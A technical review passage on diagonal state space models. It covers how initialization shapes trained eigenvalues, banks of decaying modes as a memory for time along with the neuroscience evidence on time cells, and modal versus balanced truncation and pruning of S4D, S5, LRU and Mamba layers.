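On at least one image task, the initialization of an S4D model has a large influence on its trained eigenvalues. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) plots these eigenvalues for three initializations. S4D-Lin ended with eigenvalues in spiral-like clusters, while those of S4D-Inv were more evenly spread in angle. The paper's own initialization, S4D-DFouT, spaces the angles evenly in discrete time, and its eigenvalues kept their original distribution throughout training. If the data determined the modes, the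 three models should have ended with similar eigenvalues. Their accuracies were 90.4, 90.7 and 89.9 percent respectively, so quite different sets of modes work about equally well on this task.

Training can also select among the initial decay rates without changing them, by giving useful modes larger read weights. Solozabal and colleagues found that in the first layer of a trained S4D-Lin model, only channels with step sizes in a narrow range contributed much to the output. If those step sizes were present at initialization, the model only had to learn which channels to use.

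Training may fail when the starting range excludes a useful value. Path-X images have rows of 128 pixels, so a step size of 2/128, or about 0.016, returns every S4D-Lin mode to its original angle after exactly one row. Solozabal and colleagues report that S4D-Lin failed when its step sizes started between 0.0001 and 0.01, which excludes this value, but reached 96 percent when they raised the upper limit to 0.1. However, Guan and colleagues obtained their 91 to 93 percent from the narrower range, so other training settings must matter too.

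### Agreement across seeds

Rickenbach and colleagues trained their models with four random seeds and found similar overall patterns. But they compared histograms, which cannot show whether individual modes agree. Two runs would have identical histograms even if the slow mode stored punctuation and the fast mode stored nouns in one run, and the reverse in the other. Neither this study nor the comparisons of initializations by Guan and colleagues and by Solozabal and colleagues match individual modes across seeds, and none of them covers the first version of Mamba.

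An experiment on image networks suggests that a shared start could make neurons agree more closely across networks. Brown and colleagues had found poor agreement between the neurons of separately trained networks. They also trained a second network on top of the frozen first few layers of another. Sharing just two blocks of layers made the neurons in the later layers agree much better.

S4D's deterministic start is a weaker constraint than the shared layers in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Those layers gave both networks the same features to build on. Two S4D runs start with the same decay rates and with every write weight at 1, but their read weights, step sizes and the weights connecting their layers start at random. The channel feeding a mode may therefore carry different information in each run, so the mode could store something different even if its decay rate stayed the same.

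## Banks of decaying modes as a memory for time

In some models of human and animal memory, researchers choose the decay rates of the modes in advance so that the bank as a whole records when events happened. The individual modes are inputs to other units, each of which responds to events at a particular delay.

### What a single mode records

In continuous time, a real mode follows x′ = −sx + f(t), where f is the input and the positive number s is the mode's rate. At any moment the mode holds the sum (strictly, the integral) of all past inputs, each multiplied by

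e^(−sτ)

where τ is the input's age. As a function of s, this sum is the Laplace transform of the past, a standard tool in engineering mathematics. Each mode holds the value of the transform at one rate, and a bank of modes samples it at several. The eigenvalue λ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 0.105 per step.

An oscillating mode samples the same transform at a complex rate. At initialization, the modes of an S4D-Lin channel all have the same decay rate, so each measures how much of its own frequency the recent input contains.

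If only one input has arrived, two modes are enough to determine its size and age, but one mode is not. With decay rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per step, the slow mode divided by the fast one is e^(0.1τ) for an input τ steps old, whatever its size, so a ratio of 2.72 means the input is ten steps old. Two inputs have four unknowns, two sizes and two ages, so two modes are not enough.

### From decays to delays

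Subtracting the fast mode from the slow one gives each past input the weight

e^(−0.1τ) − e^(−0.2τ)

The two modes cancel for an input that has just arrived, and a very old input has faded from both. The weight is largest at τ = 10 ln 2, about 6.9 steps. The layer with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 also subtracted one mode from another, and its output peaked three steps after the input. These peaks are broad. The weight peaking at 6.9 steps stays above half its maximum from 1.6 to 19.2 steps.

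Shankar and Howard (2012), in *Optimally fuzzy temporal memory*, show how to make the peaks sharper. Subtracting neighbouring modes approximates a derivative with respect to the rate s. Each derivative of e^(−sτ) brings down a factor of −τ, so after k derivatives the weight on an input of age τ is, apart from its sign and a constant,

τ^k e^(−sτ)

The first factor grows with age and the second shrinks, and their product peaks at τ = k/s. With k = 8, the derivatives at rate 0.8 give a unit that responds most to inputs ten steps old. If F(s) is the Laplace transform, the unit for delay k/s has the value

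(−1)^k s^(k+1) F^(k)(s) / k!

where F^(k) is the k-th derivative. This is an approximate inverse of the transform, and as k grows it approaches an exact copy of the past.

For finite k the copy is blurred, and the blur grows in proportion to the input's age. With k = 8, an input from 10 steps ago is spread over units with a standard deviation of 4.7 steps. For an input from 100 steps ago, the standard deviation is 47 steps.

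A finite bank has no exact derivatives, so Shankar and Howard replace them with differences between neighbouring modes, using k neighbours on each side. These differences pass on noise in the input without amplifying it, but noise in the modes themselves is more harmful. Shankar and Howard estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to c^k, where c is the relative gap between one unit's delay and the next. With k = 8, making the gap ten times smaller therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of 100 million. The same difficulty makes it hard to use a kernel to tell apart modes with nearly equal eigenvalues.

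### Why the delays form a geometric series

Shankar and Howard make each delay a fixed multiple of the one before. If each delay is twice the last, 11 units cover delays from 1 to 1,024 steps. With k = 8, the bank also needs 16 extra modes at its ends to compute the differences. A shift register, which stores every past value separately, would need 1,024 places.

The blur grows with age, so evenly spaced units would overlap more at longer delays, and many would hold nearly the same information. Geometric spacing keeps the overlap constant.

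They also calculate how much this spacing helps with prediction when a signal's correlations fade so slowly that no timescale stands out. In one example with 100 units, a shift register keeps 4.5 percent of the information useful for predicting the next value, while an idealized memory with geometric spacing keeps 28 percent. The idealized memory averages the past over separate bins, and it could not update those averages without the original values. The decaying modes only approximate this memory. A shift register can be better if the relevant timescale is known and short.

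Geometric spacing gives a logarithmic timeline, so slowing the whole input by a factor of two shifts the pattern of activity by one unit. The modes have the same property before any subtraction. If their rates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, an input of age 2τ leaves the same value in the second mode as an input of age τ leaves in the first.

Mamba's default rates, from −1 to −16 in equal steps, don't have this property. Half of a channel's modes start with time constants within a factor of 1.8 of one another.

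### Cells that decay and cells that wait

If the brain uses such a memory, it should contain two kinds of cells. According to *Cognitive computation using neural representations of time and space* (2020), the cells that hold the Laplace transform should all respond as soon as an event happens, then return exponentially to their usual firing rate, at many different speeds. Cells of the second kind should fire one after another, each after its own delay.

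Neuroscientists call the second kind time cells and find them in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering events. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, recorded 625 hippocampal neurons in four rats. The rats explored an object, ran on a treadmill for eight seconds, and then had to choose one of two pots depending on which object they had seen. 159 of the neurons qualified as time cells.

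Earlier studies had found that cells firing later in a delay also fire for longer. Averaging across trials could produce this pattern, because a cell whose timing varies between trials will seem to fire for longer than it does. Cao and colleagues therefore estimated each cell's timing separately on every trial. The timing did vary more for later cells, so averaging probably explains part of the earlier result. But even within single trials, response width grew linearly with the delay, and the 131 cells in the final analysis were spread evenly along a logarithmic time axis, both as the theory predicts.

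The evidence for decaying cells comes mainly from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Tsao, Sugar and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating time from experience in lateral entorhinal cortex*, let rats search for food in a box for twelve trials of about four minutes each, changing the wall colour between trials. Of 451 cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex, 20.4 percent responded to time alone, compared with 2.0 percent of cells in the hippocampal area CA3. The entorhinal cells' firing rose or fell gradually, with a range of time constants. A decoder using the activity of all the cells in one animal identified which of 24 periods of the session a moment came from with 88.0 percent accuracy, compared with 4.2 percent by chance.

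These changes took minutes to hours, much longer than the delays of time cells. *Cognitive computation using neural representations of time and space* also cites an experiment that gives evidence for cells that decay over shorter times. Two macaques looked at images for five seconds each, and 109 of 349 entorhinal neurons responded when an image appeared. Nearly all of them began responding at about the same time, a median of 0.16 seconds after the image appeared. The time they took to return 63 percent of the way to their usual firing varied much more. The median was 0.23 seconds, but a tenth of the cells took more than 1.29 seconds, and a few took longer than the image was on screen. Researchers call such neurons temporal context cells.

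Other brain areas show similar patterns. Cao (2024) found strong evidence for a continuous range of decay rates, instead of one or two, in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of rodents reproducing a time interval. *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex* reports cells that respond to the start of a video and then decay at different rates.

In the rat experiment, however, cells without gradual changes also carried information about time. When Tsao and colleagues trained a decoder only on cells their analysis had not classed as responding to time, it reached 77.2 percent accuracy, compared with 79.2 percent for equally large random samples of all the cells. Useful information about time can therefore be spread across a population whose individual units show no clear decay.

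When rats instead ran the same figure-eight route repeatedly, the decoder became worse at distinguishing laps but better at estimating how far into a lap the rat was. Tsao and colleagues conclude that the cells change with the animal's experience rather than acting as a clock. That is compatible with a bank of decaying modes, whose state also depends on its input and would repeat if the input repeated.

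*Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) says that theory, behaviour and neural recordings are very unlikely to agree by chance, but that work on a complete theory has barely begun. The recordings show that hippocampal time cells and entorhinal cells with decaying activity both exist, but not that the hippocampus computes the time cells' delays from the entorhinal decays.

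### Networks with a built-in timeline

*DeepSITH* (Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues, 2021) built the theory into a deep network (SITH stands for scale-invariant temporal history). Each layer keeps a logarithmic timeline for every input feature. The timelines are fixed, and training changes only the weights that combine them into features for the next layer. The paper notes that the Laplace transform in this memory is a recurrent network with a fixed diagonal matrix. In the terms used here, it is a diagonal SSM with frozen eigenvalues.

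DeepSITH reached 97.4 percent accuracy on handwritten digits presented pixel by pixel in a scrambled order, compared with 90.2 percent for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. It also learned to add two marked numbers from sequences of up to 5,000 steps without any change to its settings. Its top layer covered delays of up to 4,320 steps with only 13 units per feature.

In the program, however, Jacques and colleagues computed the delayed responses directly from the stored input instead of using decaying modes, because the derivatives become inaccurate for large k and they used k as high as 125. The modal and delay coordinates are equivalent in theory, but converting one into the other was too error-prone for these experiments.

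SITHCon, from *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling* (2021), slides learned filters along a logarithmic timeline and keeps only the strongest match for each. If the input slows down, the match moves to a later position but stays equally strong, apart from small errors and effects at the ends of the timeline. The network can therefore recognize a slower version of a pattern it has seen at only one speed. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) uses the same kind of two-stage memory in agents that learn from rewards.

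Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, connect this work to SSMs directly. They compared five recurrent networks on an artificial language in which three letters form a word, three words form a sentence, and so on. The networks had to classify nine sequences of 81 letters. All five had linear recurrences, and each added a constraint to the one before:

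| Network | Recurrence | Decay rates | Read weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dense | Random start | Dense |
| 2 | A separate dense block for each feature | Random start | Dense |
| 3 | Diagonal | Time constants evenly spaced | Dense |
| 4 | Diagonal | Time constants in a geometric series | Dense |
| 5 (SITH-RNN) | Diagonal, frozen | Time constants in a geometric series | One short pattern, repeated along the bank |

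Sarkar and Howard trained the networks at one speed, then tested them on sequences up to 729 times slower. The dense network had learned the task but began to fail as soon as the speed changed. Each added constraint helped, and SITH-RNN was correct at every speed with less than 0.05 percent as many trainable weights as the dense network.

The modes of SITH-RNN respond at once and decay at different rates, like temporal context cells. Its read weights turn them into units that peak one after another, like time cells. The repeated pattern consists of seven trained weights that must add up to zero, like the 1 and −1 in the subtraction above. When Sarkar and Howard removed either the geometric rates or the repeated pattern, units with the same response shape at every timescale no longer appeared. A timeline therefore depends on how the layer reads its modes as well as on the diagonal recurrence.

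Sarkar and Howard see S4D and Mamba as using the same diagonal design with a different set of rates, and argue that Mamba therefore has no built-in way to handle new speeds. They did not train either model on their task. Mamba could in principle adapt by taking smaller steps when its input slows down, but it would have to learn to detect the change in speed.

Every feature in SITH-RNN has the same 50 decay rates, so each eigenvalue occurs nine times in a layer. The recurrence alone would allow any mixing of the nine features at a given rate. The features stay separate because each one feeds its own bank. Identifying which feature a mode represents therefore requires knowing the wiring, since the decay rate determines only the mode's timescale.

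### Polynomial coordinates

The coordinates of the HiPPO matrix describe the past in a third way, by the overall shape of the input history. The simplest useful example is a state of two numbers, with the timescale set so that the modes again have rates 0.1 and 0.2. Apart from constant factors, the first HiPPO coordinate is the slow mode, which is a weighted total of past inputs, and the second is twice the fast mode minus the slow one. The second coordinate gives positive weight to inputs less than 6.9 steps old and negative weight to older ones, so it measures whether the input has recently gone up or down.

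The table shows what an input of 1 leaves in each kind of coordinate as it ages:

| Age (steps) | Slow mode | Fast mode | Slow − fast (delay) | 2 × fast − slow (trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.522 |
| 7 | 0.497 | 0.247 | 0.250 | −0.003 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.117 | −0.099 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Any two of these four columns determine the other two. Larger states add further polynomials, which capture finer detail.

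Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, regard the states of modern SSMs as opaque summaries and try to give HiPPO some of the same abilities without losing the meaning of its coordinates. One of their five variants, Salience HiPPO, multiplies the whole update by a positive number g that a small network computes from the current input and the state:

x′ = g(t) (Ax + bf)

Like Mamba's step size, g speeds up or slows down the layer's clock. When time is measured on that clock, the coordinates are still polynomial coefficients, so researchers can calculate how much weight each past moment has in the memory.

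Goffinet and colleagues tested this on a version of the copying task that Gu and Dao used to motivate Mamba. The trained model raised g for the marked tokens and lowered it for the rest. It scored 100 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for the plain HiPPO memory and 81.0 percent for a one-layer S4D of about the same size. A larger, two-layer S4D reached 96.9 percent, so the task does not require readable coordinates.

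Another variant, Multiscale HiPPO, stores polynomial coefficients for a continuous range of timescales, spaced logarithmically as in Shankar and Howard's memory. A single system could summarize the past over horizons differing by a factor of more than 1,000, and it did so about as well as or better than separate HiPPO systems that were each designed for one timescale.

The readable memories did worse than Mamba on ordinary text. When predicting Wikipedia articles one character at a time, Mamba had a perplexity of 5.54, compared with 6.80 for plain HiPPO with a nonlinear readout and 7.52 for Salience HiPPO. A variant with an explicit store of associations had a perplexity of 20.41, although it had scored 100 percent on a recall task where S4D stayed near chance. Goffinet and colleagues recommend their models for work where transparency matters more than accuracy.

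### Which coordinates to read

If modal, delay and polynomial coordinates can all describe the same state, interpretability does not single out the modes. Like the balanced basis, the delay and polynomial coordinates are useful for questions that the modes don't help with. The delay coordinate is more useful for recovering the input from about seven steps ago, and the polynomial coordinates are better for describing the input's general course.

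In newer models such as the LRU, modes have an advantage over delay and polynomial coordinates. Those coordinates combine several modes, so their meaning is clear only if the modes all receive the same signal. Modes within a channel of S4D or DSS receive the same signal once they are rescaled to have equal write weights. In the LRU, each mode stores its own mixture of channels, so subtracting a fast mode from a slow one generally compares two different signals.

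In Mamba, the write map B_t can send one token mainly to the slow mode and the next mainly to the fast one, so the difference between the modes depends on which tokens arrived as well as when. Salience HiPPO avoids this problem because its write vector b never changes. Mamba's modes still have fixed relative decay rates, but its state is not in general a timeline of its input.

Even in S4D, a bank of modes that could support many delay units doesn't necessarily use them. Each channel has one set of read weights, so it computes one combination of its modes, whereas SITH-RNN computes a series of combinations for each feature. Mamba's read map C_t changes with the token, so it can read different combinations from the same bank at different tokens.

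A mode's time constant can also be a poor guide to its role in the output. Suppose a layer's output is its slow mode minus its fast mode, which has a time constant of five steps. An input of 1 then contributes 0 when it arrives and 0.25 seven steps later. Without the fast mode, these contributions would be 1 and 0.50, and the layer would respond most strongly to the newest input. The fast mode holds mainly recent inputs, but in this layer it suppresses their effect on the output.

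## Removing modes from time-invariant models

If modes are separate units of memory, deleting one should remove only what that mode contributed to the network, and the loss from deleting two should equal the sum of the losses from deleting each alone. Researchers have tried many such deletions to make models smaller and faster, and their results test this prediction.

Deleting a mode cannot show whether it is meaningful. A mode may hold a clear record of the input, but if the output doesn't depend on that mode, deleting it has no effect on the output. A mode may also be indispensable only because it cancels part of another mode, as the fast mode does in the layer with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5.

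### Why the costs do not add up

That layer outputs its slow mode minus its fast one. One measure of its strength is the energy of its kernel, the sum of the squared kernel values, which equals the variance of the output when the input is white noise of variance 1. A single mode with residue r has the energy

r²/(1 − λ²)

This gives 5.26 for the slow mode and 1.33 for the fast one, or 6.60 together. The whole layer has an energy of only 2.96, because the two modes respond to the same inputs and partly cancel:

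5.26 + 1.33 − 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 2.96

The effect of deleting a mode depends on which other modes are present. Deleting the fast mode raises the layer's energy from 2.96 to 5.26. Deleting the slow mode produces an error with an energy of 5.26, more than the 2.96 from switching off the whole layer.

### Modal and balanced truncation

Engineers call the deletion of coordinates from the diagonal form modal truncation. Balanced truncation instead drops the weakest coordinates of the balanced form, which engineers find from the two Gramians. With one input and real eigenvalues, the controllability Gramian P has the entries b_i b_k/(1 − λ_i λ_k). The observability Gramian Q has the same entries with read weights in place of write weights. In the example, P is

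[ 5.26  1.82 ]

[ 1.82  1.33 ]

and Q is the same except that its off-diagonal entries are −1.82. The least input energy that can bring the state to x is xᵀP⁻¹x, and a state x with no further input produces the output energy xᵀQx.

Rescaling a mode changes both Gramians, P and Q, so neither can rank coordinates by itself. But the eigenvalues of PQ stay the same under any state transformation T, which turns P into T⁻¹P(T⁻¹)ᵀ, Q into TᵀQT, and therefore PQ into T⁻¹PQT. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values, 4.72 and 0.79 in the example. If the Gramians' off-diagonal entries were zero, the singular values would be 5.26 and 1.33, the values for each mode on its own.

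Balanced truncation guarantees that the size of the output error is at most the size of the input times twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values, where the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares. *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (Ezoe and Sato, 2024) also gives a lower limit on the worst case, which is the largest discarded value times the size of the input. For the example, the worst-case error must lie between 0.79 and 1.57 times the size of the input. Bhattacharya points out that the upper bound does not cover a layer from which modes have simply been deleted.

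The table compares three ways to replace the two modes with one:

| Version | Eigenvalue | Kernel at j = 0 | j = 3 | j = 10 | j = 20 | Error energy | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Fast mode deleted | 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Fast mode deleted, read weight refitted | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
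| Balanced truncation | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.14 |

Balanced truncation has the smallest error, but most of its advantage over plain deletion does not require new axes. Lowering the slow mode's read weight from 1 to 0.65 alone cuts the error energy from 1.33 to 0.71. Balanced truncation produces a mode with a time constant of 16 steps, while the original modes had time constants of 9.5 and 1.4, so a compressed layer can work well even if none of its modes existed in the original.

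Deleting modes one at a time can miss redundancy. In the earlier layer with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.91 and residues of 1, the modes individually score 5.26 and 5.82. Both look essential, and deleting either one removes about half the output. Yet a single mode can almost reproduce the layer's kernel, as reflected in the Hankel singular values of 11.07 and 0.008. This redundancy lies across the modal axes, unlike that of a mode with a tiny residue, which lies along the mode's own axis.

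### Deleting modes from trained networks

The largest tests of modal truncation use S4D and S5, the model of Smith, Warrington and Linderman in which all channels share one state (its name has nothing to do with the group S5). Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, introduced a method called LAST. It scores each mode by

|r|²/(1 − |λ|)²

where |r| is the length of the mode's write weights times the length of its read weights. This is the square of the most that the mode can amplify any input. LAST then divides each score by the sum of all scores in the same layer that are at least as large, so that it can rank modes from different layers in one list.

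Gwak and colleagues removed modes from S5 and S4D without retraining and tested the models on ten tasks. On average, removing 33 percent of the modes in S5 lowered accuracy by 0.52 percentage points, and removing 25 percent in S4D lowered it by 0.32. These losses are small partly because, on the Long Range Arena tasks, they chose the largest fraction that kept the loss below one point. Random removal is a more informative comparison. Removing the same number of randomly chosen modes from S5 lowered accuracy by 29.5 points, so modes differ greatly in importance, and the important ones can largely be identified from their eigenvalues and weights.

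S4D could lose 80 percent of its modes on text classification, but less than 10 percent on images or Path-X. Gwak and colleagues suggest that S4D's modes are harder to remove because each serves a particular channel.

LAST most often removed modes that decay or oscillate quickly. It removed modes that oscillate very quickly partly because converting to discrete time divides each mode's write weight by its continuous-time rate, so these modes have small write weights.

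Gwak and colleagues justify the method with a proof that the squared error is at most the sum of the removed modes' scores, multiplied by the input energy. The proof drops the products between modes, so the bound fails when modes reinforce each other. In the layer with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.91, the modes amplify a steady input by 10 and 11.1, so removing both causes an error of 21.1 times the input. The square of 21.1 is about 446, twice the sum of the scores, which is 223. The ranking may still be useful without the guarantee.

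*AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) keeps LAST's procedure but scores each mode by its energy, |r|²/(1 − |λ|²). The two scores can rank modes differently. A mode with λ = 0.999 and residue 0.05 can amplify a steady input by a factor of 50, compared with 10 for a mode with λ = 0.9 and residue 1, so LAST would keep the first, slower-decaying mode. Their energies are 1.25 and 5.26, so AIRE-Prune would keep the second.

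On the six Long Range Arena tasks, AIRE-Prune removed an average of 60.8 percent of S5's modes and lost 0.29 points of accuracy, while LAST removed 33.3 percent and lost 0.56. On four of the tasks, including Pathfinder, where it removed 80 percent of the modes, AIRE-Prune's reported accuracy matches the full model's to two decimal places. The Pathfinder result is surprising, since LAST lost 0.70 points there after removing only 30 percent.

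AIRE-Prune treats the energies of modes as additive, which in the two-mode example would give more than twice the layer's true energy. It also removes entire layers at high pruning levels on Pathfinder and Path-X. Part of the redundancy there must come from the network having more layers than it needs, which is little evidence about individual modes.

### Balanced truncation of trained networks

Ezoe and Sato applied balanced truncation to DSS networks. One network, with 128 modes per channel, classified film reviews with 82.2 percent accuracy, but halving the number of modes reduced this to 50.1 percent, no better than guessing. Almost all the Hankel singular values were large, so the layers had little redundancy in any basis.

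After truncation to 8 modes and retraining, however, the network reached 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent for a network trained with 8 modes from the usual initialization. The comparison favours the truncated network because it kept its other trained parameters and was trained twice. Retraining without removing any modes also raised accuracy, from 82.2 to 83.6 percent. The result shows that 8 modes are enough for this task, but not that the other 120 were redundant in the network trained with all 128.

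Forgione and colleagues compare the two bases most directly, because they applied both kinds of truncation to the same trained networks. They trained LRUs with six layers of 100 modes to predict the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, then counted how many coordinates they could remove from each layer before the fit got worse by 1 percent.

They also tried a gentler alternative to deletion, which assumes that a removed coordinate jumps immediately to the value it would settle at under the current input. This replaces a single mode's memory with a direct connection of strength cb/(1 − λ) from input to output. In the two-mode example, it would replace the fast mode with −2 times the current input, which would make the response to steady inputs exact.

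| Training | Modes deleted | Modes replaced by settled value | Balanced coordinates deleted | Balanced coordinates replaced by settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 35 | 28 | 43 |
| Penalty on eigenvalue sizes | 0 | 91 | 56 | 73 |
| Penalty on Hankel singular values | 18 | 76 | 89 | 91 |

With standard training, balanced truncation scores 28 against 3 for modal truncation when coordinates are deleted, but 43 against 35 when they are replaced by their settled values. Most of the apparent disadvantage of the modal basis thus came from discarding the steady response along with the memory. The modal methods also used a weaker ranking, removing modes in order of decay rate and ignoring the read and write weights, which LAST and AIRE-Prune take into account.

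The second row shows the same effect in an extreme form. The penalty pushed many eigenvalues towards zero. A mode with eigenvalue zero has no memory, but it still passes the current input to the output. Deleting such modes therefore damages the model, but a direct connection from input to output can replace them without loss.

Training also affected which basis was better for compression. With a penalty on eigenvalue sizes, the modal basis allowed more removals (91 against 73), while with a penalty on Hankel singular values, the balanced basis allowed more (91 against 76). The study covers only one dataset and one trained network per row, but it suggests that neither basis is inherently better at revealing an LRU's redundancy.

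### Training a network to be compressible

Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, applied the Hankel penalty to larger classification tasks. Their models follow S5 but store each oscillating mode as a real 2 × 2 block. With 70 percent of the state removed and no retraining, the accuracies were:

| Task | LAST | Balanced truncation, standard training | Balanced truncation, Hankel penalty |
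|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 36.7 | 42.0 | 81.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 89.2 | 13.4 | 99.2 |
| Film reviews | 85.1 | 71.0 | 87.2 |

Training with the penalty kept accuracy on digits at 98.9 percent with 80 percent of the state removed, compared with 11.1 percent after standard training. The paper's abstract describes the regularized layers as up to 10 times more compressible, but its list of contributions applies this factor to accuracy after strong compression, which is closer to what these figures show.

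The first two columns compare modal and balanced truncation at the same budget, and modal truncation did better on two of the three tasks. The comparison is inexact because Schwerdtner and colleagues took the LAST figures from plots of separately trained networks. Those networks also processed images and reviews in both directions, while their own networks processed them in one. Modal truncation had its largest advantage on digits, where both sets of networks processed the input in one direction.

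This does not contradict the error bound. The bound limits only the error in the linear part of a single layer, and it is large when the discarded Hankel singular values are large. The errors then pass through nonlinear functions and further layers, so a layer that differs less from the original in the worst case can do more harm to the classification.

*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* instead removes balanced coordinates while an LRU is still learning. On most tasks, the method attempts four reductions during the first tenth of training and returns the model to diagonal form after each. On images, it shrank the state from 384 modes per layer to about 93 and reached 85.7 percent accuracy. A network with 93 modes from the start reached 81.8 percent, and one that kept all 384 reached 86.5 percent. The extra modes helped early in training, even though the finished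 network did not need them.

On Pathfinder, starting large gave no such advantage. Networks with about 51 modes per layer reached 97.9 percent accuracy whether they started at that size or were reduced to it, compared with 98.3 percent for networks with 256 modes.

Early removal works only if directions that are unimportant at first stay unimportant. In a small LRU with eight modes, the researchers tracked the Hankel singular values throughout training and found that their order soon became stable. The ranking of balanced directions persists in this case, but the modes need not, because each reduction computes a new set of eigenvalues. The researchers also tried the Hankel penalty on digits, where it made training more than ten times slower and lowered the full model's accuracy from 97.3 to 95.9 percent.

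### How much modes overlap

Modal truncation works better in these networks than the two-mode example would suggest. One likely reason is that most of their modes oscillate. Suppose one white-noise input drives two modes with continuous-time decay rates s_1 and s_2 and frequencies ω_1 and ω_2. For small step sizes, the strength of their correlation is

2√(s_1 s_2) / √((s_1 + s_2)² + (ω_1 − ω_2)²)

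With S4D-Lin's starting values, the correlation is 0.30 between modes with neighbouring frequencies and 0.16 between modes two places apart. In S4D-Real, which has no oscillation, the correlation is 0.94 between the modes with rates −1 and −2, and above 0.99 between those with rates −15 and −16. Deleting a mode from S4D-Lin should therefore be much closer to removing an independent contribution than deleting one from S4D-Real.

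Many input channels reduce the overlap further. In S5 and the LRU, the correlation is also multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two modes' write weights, so modes that store very different mixtures of channels hardly overlap even if their eigenvalues are close. Training can change all these quantities, and real inputs are not white noise, so the figures are only a guide to trained networks.

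Together with the pruning results, this suggests that much of the redundancy in ordinary S5 networks lies along the modal axes, in modes that contribute little by themselves. Forgione and colleagues' comparison of 43 with 35 removals suggests that standard training leaves some redundancy across the axes too, though less than plain deletion implies. Modes in such networks make roughly separate contributions to the output, but the Hankel penalty can make balanced directions just as easy to remove. In selective models, the overlap also changes with the write and read maps, so pruning Mamba or Mamba-2 requires knowing which modes a given text uses.

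## Which modes a trained Mamba uses on a given input

In a time-invariant layer, a mode's eigenvalue and residue are the same for every text, so methods such as LAST can score the mode from the trained weights. Mamba computes its write and read maps from each token, so how much a mode contributes to the output depends on the text as well as the weights. Bhattacharya measured these contributions in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

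### Splitting a channel's output into modes

At token t, a channel of a Mamba-1 layer with 16 modes has the output

y_t = g_t (C_(t,1) x_(t,1) + … + C_(t,16) x_(t,16) + D u_t)

Here x_(t,i) is the content of mode i, C_(t,i) is its read weight and u_t is the channel's input. The term D u_t passes the input straight to the output, and g_t is a gate that the layer computes from the token. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each mode:

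m_(t,i) = g_t C_(t,i) x_(t,i)

The modes of a channel do not affect one another's content. If the layer's input stays the same, deleting mode i therefore removes exactly m_(t,i) from the output, and deleting several modes removes the sum of their terms. The squared error over a stretch of text, or window, is the square of this sum, added up over all tokens. Expanding the square leaves only products of two contributions, so it is enough to store

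G_ij = Σ_t m_(t,i) m_(t,j)

for every pair of modes. The error from deleting any set of modes is the sum of G_ij over all i and j in the set.

Suppose one mode contributes 2, 1 and 0 at three successive tokens, and another contributes −1, −1 and 1. Then G_11 = 5, G_22 = 3 and G_12 = −3. Deleting the first mode causes an error of 5 and deleting the second an error of 3, but deleting both causes an error of only 5 + 3 − 2 × 3 = 2. This matches the modes' combined contributions of 1, 0 and 1, whose squares sum to 2.

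For 16 modes, the table G holds 136 different numbers. After one pass through the text, it gives the error for all 65,536 possible subsets of modes. Bhattacharya checked 4,464 cases by deleting modes in running models, and the predicted errors typically matched the measured ones to about one part in a million. The table covers only the output of a single layer. Deleting modes there also changes the inputs to later layers, so the effect on the model's predictions must be measured separately.

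As in time-invariant layers, a mode's contribution does not depend on its arbitrary scale, because the read weight cancels any rescaling of the content, even one that varies from token to token. A fixed mixture of two modes would change their contributions, but the decay rates in Mamba-1 rule out such mixtures.

In Mamba-2, the calculation stops being exact after the gate, because the layer then divides its channels' outputs by their root mean square. Suppose two channels output 3 and 4, which become 0.85 and 1.13 after the division. If a mode supplies all of the second channel's output and none of the first's, deleting it leaves 3 and 0, which become 1.41 and 0. The first channel's normalized output rises by two thirds, although the mode contributed nothing to that channel.

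For Mamba-2, Bhattacharya therefore calculates the contributions before this division. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes the compression of a large language model containing Mamba-2 layers. The developers also ranked state coordinates before the division, and used the ranking to cut the state from 128 to 96 coordinates per group of heads.

### The important modes change with the text

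Bhattacharya took 96 windows of 1,024 tokens from English prose, code and technical text, and kept half the modes in each channel, using two rules to choose them. The first rule kept the modes with the highest average energy (the sum of squared contributions, G_ii) across half of the windows, and used that same set for every text. The second chose a new set for each remaining window, using the energies in that window.

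In the most affected layer of each model, the same-window set's error was 0.44 to 0.57 times the fixed set's. The fixed set therefore made about twice the error and, because these errors are square roots of energies, lost about four times as much energy. Neither rule finds the best possible set, because both ignore the products between different modes.

In the smaller Mamba-1 models, the effect is concentrated somewhat past the middle of the network (layers 14 to 17 of 24 in the 130-million-parameter model). In the last layers, the two rules do about equally well. Near the start and end of the network, a typical channel gets most of its output from about two modes, which any sensible choice of eight will include. In the affected layers, the output comes from five to eight modes, so the choice matters more. In Mamba-2, the effect appears throughout the network.

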